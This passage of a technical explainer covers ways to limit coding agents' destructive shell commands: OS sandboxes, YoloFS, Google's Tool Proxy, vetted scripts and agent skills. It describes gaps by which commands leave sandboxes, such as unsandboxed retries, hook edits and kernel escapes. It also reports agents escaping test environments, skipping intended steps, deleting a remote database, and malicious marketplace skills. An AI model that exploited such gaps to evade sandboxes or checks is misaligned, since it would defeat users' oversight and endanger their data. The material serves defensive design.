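First, the harness creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files, deleting folders or opening network connections. Landlock will deny every listed action unless a rule allows it. Next, the harness adds rules that each permit certain actions in a folder and everything below it. Finally, a process applies the ruleset to itself and starts the shell.

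The shell and all the programs it starts inherit Landlock's restrictions. They can add more restrictions but can't remove any. Landlock can't grant access that the user's account lacks.

For `clean-builds.sh`, stored in `/usr/local/bin`, the rules could be roughly these:

| Location | Read files | Run programs | Change or delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/usr` | yes | yes | no |
| `~/projects` | yes | no | yes |
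| Everywhere else | no | no | no |

If a mistake in the script made `rm` try to delete a photograph in `~/pictures`, `rm` would have to call the kernel to remove the file, and the kernel would return an error because no rule permits the deletion. A Python program would get the same error, so the many alternatives to `rm` that defeat a deny list would fail here too. NVIDIA also favors enforcing limits in the operating system, because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but has no control over the other programs that the command launches.

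The sandbox's rules are still much coarser than the script's. Landlock can permit deletion in `~/projects`, but it has no rule for folders named `build` whose contents haven't changed for 30 days. The sandbox protects everything outside `~/projects`, but only the script's own text protects the source code inside it. If a one-time `find` command runs under the same rules, the sandbox is the only protection, and that source code has none.

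Landlock's network rules apply to ports, the numbers that computers use to tell services apart. Nearly all secure websites use port 443, so a rule that lets an agent reach a package registry through that port also lets it reach an attacker's website.

A harness can restrict which sites a command can reach by sending all traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination before passing the connection on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this setup in Claude Code. On Linux, Claude Code limits file access with bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system.

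### When a sandbox gets in the way

Agents often have good reasons to go beyond their sandbox. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox didn't suit the work, blocking test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, among other things. Such restrictions are also hard to loosen while a command is running. Landlock can't loosen its rules for a running process, and bubblewrap sets up a command's view of the files at launch, so the harness has to restart the command to give it more access.

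When a command fails in the sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it without the sandbox. This replaces a limit set by the operating system with an approval prompt, so users again tire of reviewing commands whose text tells them little about what will happen. After enough of these prompts, some users disable the sandbox entirely.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. If a command fails, Claude may try it again outside the sandbox. Who decides on the retry depends on the mode:

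| Mode | Decision on the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user gets a prompt |
| Auto | The automated reviewer decides |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt |

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A developer in Manual mode who has allowed `python` may get no prompt when a Python program fails inside the sandbox and is run again with full access. Li's tests showed that an allow rule could also take a command out of the sandbox in Codex.

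A user can turn off these retries. A separate setting controls what happens if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap isn't installed. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox, so users may wrongly believe their commands are sandboxed.

### What a sandbox leaves open

Even a sandbox that works perfectly doesn't protect whatever the agent needs access to. If Dana makes `~/projects` writable, `rm -rf ~` may leave her photographs intact but still delete all her source code. She can't restore the code from Git if its history is in the same folder and she hasn't copied it elsewhere.

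Claude Code's sandbox limits where commands can write, but a user has to add rules to keep them from reading the rest of the home directory. A sandboxed command that can read an SSH key and connect to an outside site can leak the key without changing any file. Anthropic warns that every kind of isolation it describes has this weakness if it allows network access.

Limits on one computer also don't extend to remote services. The `curl` command in the PocketOS case changed nothing on the developer's machine, because the deletion took place at Railway. A network limit would have stopped it only by blocking Railway, which the agent may have needed for its task. A file limit would have helped only if it hid the file containing the token.

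In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands but not built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as when the user submits a prompt. If a sandboxed command can edit a project's hook settings, it can add a hook that the harness later runs with the user's full access. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking agents from changing their own configuration files, even if the user approves the change. Running the entire harness inside a container or virtual machine closes more of these gaps.

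Processes in bubblewrap or an ordinary container share the computer's main kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine also protects against this because it has its own kernel. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December.

### YoloFS

A sandbox restricts in advance which files a command may change. Zhong and colleagues built a Linux file system, YoloFS, that instead lets the agent run commands but holds back its changes until the user accepts them.

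Suppose Dana's agent runs its `find` command under YoloFS. When `rm` deletes a build folder, YoloFS records the deletion but leaves the original on the disk. The agent no longer sees the folder, while Dana's other programs still do. If a command changes a file, YoloFS changes a copy. At the end of the session, Dana sees a list of all the changes and either commits them to her real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes. The deletions don't free any disk space until Dana commits them.

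YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by default and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. This is especially useful after a silent command such as `rm -rf`.

Some files need protection before the agent opens them, so YoloFS lets users set rules for particular paths. When a program tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user for permission. The prompt shows the file and the program, so the user doesn't have to read the code to find out that, for example, a command opens an SSH key. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

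The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted documentation, and a package build script also deleted the source code. In some tasks the harmful step was in a short script that the agent could read, while in others it was inside a compiled program.

| Agent | Agent undid the damage | Changes held for the user | Agent asked the user | Damage took effect | Command didn't run |
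|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex was less safe than its result suggests. Its sandbox blocked each command, but Codex then asked for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do, so a user could easily have approved it.

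In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage under YoloFS, the changes seemed to fit the request. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude treated this as normal behaviour. An installer and a repair tool overwrote settings files, and Claude judged the new contents acceptable. The agent would probably accept the damage from Dana's `find` command too, because it would see deleted build folders and conclude that the cleanup had worked. Dana would then have to notice this morning's build in the list of changes herself.

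The projects in these tests had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. An agent might overlook one wrong deletion among the thousands of files that a large build creates and removes. The 11 tasks also don't show how well people review a long list of changes at the end of a session. Reviewers would at least see the effects on files, and could check them once instead of at every command.

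The researchers then used 112 routine tasks to check whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, moving or deleting a file, sometimes outside the project. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. It averaged 0.4 permission requests per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 and succeeded in every task. Copilot averaged 1.3 requests and Gemini CLI 2.2.

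These averages don't include the final review, and the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so someone who reads each request and then reviews the changes would save less. But the test suggests that an agent can still finish simple tasks when its changes are held back. Holding changes back also hardly slowed the computer in the researchers' measurements, with reading and writing speeds within about 2% of the ordinary file system's.

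### Effects that nobody can take back

YoloFS can hold back changes to local files, but not web requests. If an agent sends an email, makes a payment or deletes a remote database, the effect is outside the file system, so discarding the session's changes won't reverse it.

Whether someone can undo a remote action depends on the service. On the day PocketOS lost its database, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted one through the API did not. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions would also be reversible for 48 hours. The same command from the agent would have a much less serious effect today. Atlassian introduced a similar delay after its own accident.

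Delays and backups don't help once an outsider has seen a password. If an agent leaks a key, Dana can revoke it and create a new one, but she can't take back data that someone has already copied with it. Even revoking a key can go wrong, as it did at Cline. Controls therefore have to take effect before the agent reads a secret. Claude Code's sandbox can block access to credential files and remove variables from a command's environment, but only those the user lists.

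Some tasks require a key, so Dana can't always keep every secret from the agent, but she can limit the damage from a leak. If she gives the agent a token that expires after ten minutes and can only read one staging database, a thief has at most ten minutes to read test data.

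## Giving the model vetted scripts to call

Dana could instead take away the agent's shell and let it call only scripts her colleagues have reviewed. Google began moving its engineers towards a similar arrangement years before coding agents existed, because experienced people type destructive commands by mistake too. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives the example of an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a cluster (a group of computers) that isn't serving users, but shuts it down in one that is. The engineer may have mistyped the cluster's name, pasted the wrong command or typed in the wrong terminal window.

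Under Google's Zero Touch Prod project, every change to the systems that serve users must go through automation, pass a software check beforehand, or use an emergency route that leaves a record. Google estimates that this could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated, which implies that the rest would have been about as bad. The estimate concerns engineers, not language models. Automation also causes outages, as Atlassian's deletion script did.

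### Google's Tool Proxy

Google's engineers do most of their administrative work with command-line programs, some of which can turn off a server. Adding logs and safeguards to every one of these programs would have been difficult and expensive, so Google built Tool Proxy, a single program that runs the others on an engineer's behalf. Google's example is a command that stops a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across its data centres:

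```
tool-proxy-cli --proxy_address admin-proxy borg kill ...
```

The engineer types this on a workstation, and the first part of the line sends the rest to Tool Proxy. Tool Proxy logs the request and every check it makes. It looks up the policy for `borg` and confirms that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group. The policy also requires approval from a second person in a group of lead administrators, so Tool Proxy waits for that approval. It then starts `borg`, waits for it to finish, and returns the exit status and everything it printed. Except in emergencies, the servers refuse administrative actions that don't come through Tool Proxy, so an engineer can't skip these steps by connecting directly.

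A harness could treat an agent's commands the same way. But the policy in this example lets administrators pass `borg` any arguments, so the lead still has to judge a one-time command from its text. The lead may do better than Dana at her approval prompt, because the lead has no task that depends on the answer. Even so, the lead could still approve a command with the wrong cluster name.

For routine work, Google prefers something closer to a vetted script. *How Google protects its production services* (last updated June 2024) explains that some teams that used to log in to servers to run a few precisely defined commands now use narrow programming interfaces that offer only those operations. Teams that can't predict which commands they will need go through a proxy that authorises each command separately. If no existing procedure covers a failure, an engineer can run a debugging command once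 a colleague has approved it. A few low-level infrastructure teams keep shell access, also with a colleague's approval. Google allows access without approval only when its engineers would otherwise be locked out of their own systems.

So Google has made free-form commands rare and visible but hasn't eliminated them. Google acknowledges that even this requires extensive automation, new interfaces and dependable approval systems. A team the size of Dana's would have to choose a few operations that justify the effort.

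### Agent skills

Developers now commonly give models prepared procedures as skills. A skill is a folder with a `SKILL.md` file that describes a task and how to do it. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents or data. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and Codex and Gemini CLI also support them.

At first, the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the model's prompt. When a skill looks relevant, the model reads its `SKILL.md` and then opens or runs the other files as needed. A disk-cleaning skill might direct the model to `clean-builds.sh`. The model can run that script without reading it, so only the script's output takes up space in the prompt. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* lists this saving as one advantage of ready-made scripts, along with greater reliability and consistency than code the model writes each time.

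A skill doesn't confine the agent to its scripts. A reply in *Cursor skill integrated scripts*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explains that a skill's `scripts` folder is only a convention, and that the agent decides how to run a script through its normal shell tool. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that listing tools under a skill's `allowed-tools` heading removes the approval prompts for those tools and leaves all the others available.

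Most skills contain no scripts. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. Between 11.8% and 15.7% of skills included a script on GitHub and two of the marketplaces, compared with 44.1% on the third, ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users. Skills without scripts consist of instructions, which the model follows by writing one-time commands.

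### Guidance on commands and scripts

Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* recommends a one-off command for calling an existing tool with a few options, and a tested script when the command is complex enough to be hard to get right on the first try. It also recommends naming an exact version when a command downloads a tool, as in `npx eslint@9.0.0`, so that the command behaves the same way later.

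Complexity is an incomplete test, because `rm -rf ~` is very simple. Anthropic's guidance also considers how easily an operation goes wrong and how much consistency matters. For a code review, where many approaches work and the right one depends on context, it recommends general instructions. For a report with a preferred format, it suggests a template or a script with adjustable settings. For a database migration, which changes how a database is organised and must follow an exact sequence, it recommends fixing the whole command:

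```
python scripts/migrate.py --verify --backup
```

The sample skill includes an instruction for Claude to run exactly this script, without modifying the command or adding options. This is sensible, since a model that left out `--backup` might be unable to recover from a bad migration. But the instruction is only text in the prompt, so a model may ignore it. A team could enforce it by running `migrate.py` under a separate account, giving only that account the database password, and letting the agent run only that command under it. The agent could still write a different migration, but the database would reject it.

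Scripts for agents also need to be designed differently from scripts for people. A script that pauses at a prompt like "Delete 12 folders?" will wait forever, because agents generally can't answer a running program. Agent Skills recommends passing all choices as options and considering a `--confirm` option for destructive operations. Since the model can add `--confirm` itself, the option prevents some accidents but doesn't replace a person's approval. Agents tend to repeat commands that seem to have failed, so running a script twice should do no more harm than running it once.

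### A full design for Dana's cleanup

Suppose the colleagues make `clean-builds.sh` a separate tool and, for this job, give the agent no shell. The model can make two kinds of call:

```
clean-builds.sh --dry-run 30
clean-builds.sh --delete 7f3a
```

The dry run accepts a number of days from 14 to 365, as before. For each build folder, the script looks for a recently changed file:

```
if recent=$(find "$dir" -type f -mtime "-$days" -print -quit) &&
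   [ -z "$recent" ]; then
  echo "$dir"
fi
```

The script adds the folder to the list only if `find` finishes without an error and finds no file changed in the last 30 days. `find` also returns nothing when it can't open a folder, so a script that checked only for an empty result would treat an unreadable folder as an old one. A reviewer with half an hour has a fair chance of noticing this mistake, especially after testing the script on a folder with restricted permissions.

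The dry run prints each folder on the list with its size and the date of its newest file, but deletes nothing. It stores the list under a short code, `7f3a` in this example. The harness shows Dana the list and asks for her approval. If the model passed 30 when she asked for 90, she may notice the mistake from the dates.

The delete call accepts only the code of a list that Dana has approved, so the model can't supply a folder of its own. She may have compiled something since the dry run, so the script checks every folder on the list again and skips any that no longer qualify. It moves the rest to a holding area and deletes them after 14 days.

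Before each call, the harness copies the script to a folder the agent can't write to, checks the copy's hash, and runs the copy if the hash matches. If the harness ran the original, the file could change after the check or even during the run, as happened at Kyoto. The harness also sets PATH to the system's own program folders so that the script gets the real `find`. The script loads no other files. Google applies a similar principle on a far larger scale, running most of its production software only if it was verifiably built from peer-reviewed code.

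Finally, the harness logs the time, the script's hash, the arguments, the list Dana approved, the folders moved and the exit status. It keeps the log where the agent can't edit it. If Dana notices the following week that a folder is missing, she can find the run that moved it, then put the folder back.

The design still depends on Dana reading the list carefully. A folder named `build` that contains hand-written files would appear there with an old date, and she might approve it along with the rest. The agent could also bypass all these protections if it has an ordinary shell tool that can write to `~/projects`.

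### Promoting a recurring command to a script

Few teams could build all this for every command an agent might need, and most commands will never be run again in the same form. A team can start with one-time commands and turn the frequent or dangerous ones into vetted scripts.

Suppose the harness's log shows that agents on Dana's team deleted old build folders 11 times last month. The commands probably differed in wording, so a search for identical lines would miss most of them. A person or a model has to group them by what they did. A colleague or an agent then drafts a script, and the colleagues review it and test it on a copy of some projects that includes awkward cases, such as a folder name with a space and a build from this morning. They then record the script's hash and add it to the agent's tools. They should also stop the agent from deleting build folders any other way, or have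 the harness refer such commands to a person, because otherwise some agents will keep writing their own.

If checking one such deletion properly takes three minutes, and writing, reviewing and testing the script takes two hours, the script saves time after 40 uses. At 11 deletions a month, that takes under four months. These figures are illustrative. For a command that could destroy a customer database, the team shouldn't wait for 40 uses before writing the script.

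Google does something similar with emergency access. For its most sensitive systems, it audits every case in which an engineer receives temporary privileges, partly to learn how to improve its administrative tools so that engineers won't need such access next time.

Claude Code automates part of the process. According to Anthropic, the command `/run-skill-generator` gets a project's program running from a clean environment and records what worked, including the installation commands and the launch script. It saves this in the project as a skill, which later agents follow instead of working out the steps again. Although the procedure worked once, nobody has necessarily reviewed it, and it may contain an unnecessary step that did no harm the first time. Since the skill is part of the project's repository, colleagues can review it like other code before an agent relies on it.

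### What agents lose without a shell

An agent that can call only scripts is limited to the problems the script writers foresaw. If Dana's disk is full because a program is writing an enormous log file, `clean-builds.sh` won't help. To find the cause, the agent has to look at the largest folders, then at the files in one of them, then at the program writing to those files, and each command depends on the previous result.

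*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured this limitation on three business platforms with four models. Agents restricted to fixed tools had the lowest success rates. On ServiceNow, which manages a company's internal requests, they completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks despite having 83 tools, because many tasks required actions that no tool offered. Agents with a terminal had the highest success rate on that platform with all four models. The fixed-tool agents came closest to the others' success rates on ERPNext, a business-management system, where they had only seven tools. The number of tools seems to matter less than whether they can perform the actions the tasks require.

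*MCPWorld* (2025) compared agents on the same tasks with and without Bash. For agents that otherwise had only an application's own tools, adding Bash significantly raised the success rate on hard tasks, to 40%. Some agents used Bash to skip steps the test's designers had expected. This helps them finish tasks, but a skipped step could be a safety check.

A smaller experiment found no such gap. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gave agents one software task and either command-line programs or equivalent tools through MCP. In the main comparison, each method failed in three of 19 runs, though the MCP failures cost more. Without the smallest model's runs, MCP also failed more often. Agents didn't reliably use their assigned method, and only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. A team that adds vetted scripts but leaves the shell open can expect agents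 to keep using the shell too.

None of these comparisons measured how much damage the agents did. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) rates both approaches on 14 aspects and puts the command line ahead on setup, speed and cost, and MCP tools ahead on security, governance and scale. Models have also seen commands like `find` many times in training, but have to learn a new tool from its description. The fixed tools in these experiments weren't scripts written for the tasks, so the results are better evidence about poor coverage than about good scripts. For Dana's log file, the agent mainly needs to look around, and a checker like ShellPlan can allow much of that without allowing deletions.

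### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much prepared skills help an agent that still has shell access. The study used 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science, and 18 combinations of model and harness. Each agent attempted each task three times with skills chosen for that task and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Automatic tests checked whether each run succeeded. The skills had to contain expertise for a class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the solution to the specific task.

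The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6), probably because models already know more about programming. For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting on the task:

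| Harness and model | Success without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

Some of the self-written skills contained confidently stated errors. In other cases the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. These failures are a warning against letting agents fill a script library by themselves, but they aren't a fair test of promotion, because those agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas a promoted script starts from a command that worked and then goes through review.

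Curated skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The worst drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. But when Li and colleagues read the records of such runs, they found some real causes, such as skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method the model would have used by itself.

The average gain probably overstates what a typical skill would add. While building the benchmark, the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also supplied skills that suited each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticises this practice in existing research, because real agents have to choose from whatever skills are installed.

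The skills that helped most in SkillsBench often included executable scripts with well-chosen default settings. Dana's colleagues may therefore get better results from `clean-builds.sh`, as well as safer ones. But SkillsBench doesn't show that scripts can replace commands the model writes itself, since the agents could write shell commands in every condition. It also measures whether the agent finished the task, not whether it deleted something on the way.

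### Keeping a library current

A reviewed script can become wrong without changing. Suppose a new tool on Dana's computer starts keeping signed releases in folders called `build`. These releases may sit untouched for months, so `clean-builds.sh` would list them for deletion, even though its hash would still match.

Developers often leave the skills they copy unchanged. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) traced 3,709 copies of published skills in other people's projects. About 70% were nearly identical to the original, and developers never modified 53% of them after adoption. The copies also rarely picked up later changes to the original, which protects them from malicious updates but means they miss corrections. Gao and colleagues point out that a person who reads outdated instructions may notice the problem and work around it, while an agent may just follow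 them.

The review work grows with the number of scripts. At half an hour each, 200 scripts take 100 hours to review once, and somebody has to review them again when the systems they act on change. Reviewing each script separately also misses problems that arise when scripts are combined. One script might copy a settings file into a report, and another might send reports to a customer. Each is reasonable alone, but together they could send the customer a password from the settings file. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) makes the same point about skills and recommends checking the installed set as a whole. Two hundred scripts form 19,900 pairs, so nobody can check them all by hand.

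Agents also have trouble with large collections. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents that had to search for the right tools scored 8.4 points lower on average than agents that were given them. In SkillsBench, scores rose 10.1 points on tasks with four or more skills, compared with 19.0 on tasks with two or three, though the two groups of tasks may also have differed in other ways.

### Skills from strangers

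Dana could download a cleanup skill instead of asking her colleagues to write one. It would come as a finished script with a description and perhaps a star rating, which would make it look vetted, but she would have to find out who had vetted it and what they had checked for.

Researchers have scanned published skills several times this year. In the most recent large study, Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. One model checked each skill's files against a list of security criteria. An agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, and in most cases another model judged what happened. The scan classified 206 skills as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4% of those examined. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools, which a security tester may legitimately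 want.

These are a scanner's verdicts, not proven attacks, and people hadn't finished checking the flagged skills. Three of the study's authors work for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time. They checked more thoroughly for missed threats, reading 140 randomly chosen skills from the harmless group in full. They found no malicious ones, which puts the share of threats in that group below about 2.1% with 95% confidence.

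Other studies get very different rates because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, but it counted careless practices such as not specifying the exact version of a software library. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns serious enough to suggest malice. The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for those with only instructions, so adding an unreviewed script doesn't make a skill safer.

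Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only skills they caught misbehaving. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 that matched in containers that held fake passwords. After two researchers reviewed the suspicious runs, the team confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of those searched. One attacker had published more than half of them. The marketplaces removed all 157. The true rate is probably higher, because this method would miss a skill that matched no pattern or that waited until after the 60-second run to misbehave.

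The difference matters to someone who installs many skills. If Dana picked 20 at random, her chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 3% if 0.16% of skills were malicious, and about 67% if 5.4% were. Choosing popular skills wouldn't help her much. On skillsmp, Pandey and colleagues found threats in 5.8% of the skills with the fewest stars and 6.6% of those with the most. On ClawHub, though, the rate fell from 4.6% in the least downloaded group to 2.0% in the most downloaded.

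Marketplaces scan skills themselves, but the results are hard to use. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When they compared 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding GitHub projects, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Many alerts were evidently false, though an attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Users will probably learn to ignore warnings that appear on nearly half of all skills.

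A skill that isn't malicious can still give an agent dangerous instructions or too much access. Half the skills in the study by Pandey and colleagues appeared able to run shell commands, and 13% could access passwords or keys. Skills in Claude Code can also register hooks, according to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, and these hooks run outside the sandbox. Of the 2,871 skills that depended on other software, 99% had at least one dependency that wasn't fixed to a specific version, so the code they run can change after somebody has reviewed the skill.

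Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could take over. Marketplaces still pointed to 121 skills in them, one with more than 1,000 recorded installations. If Dana's agent downloaded one of these skills again for each job, it would run whatever a new owner had put there. Her colleagues could prevent this by reviewing the skill and having the agent run their own copy, kept with its hash.
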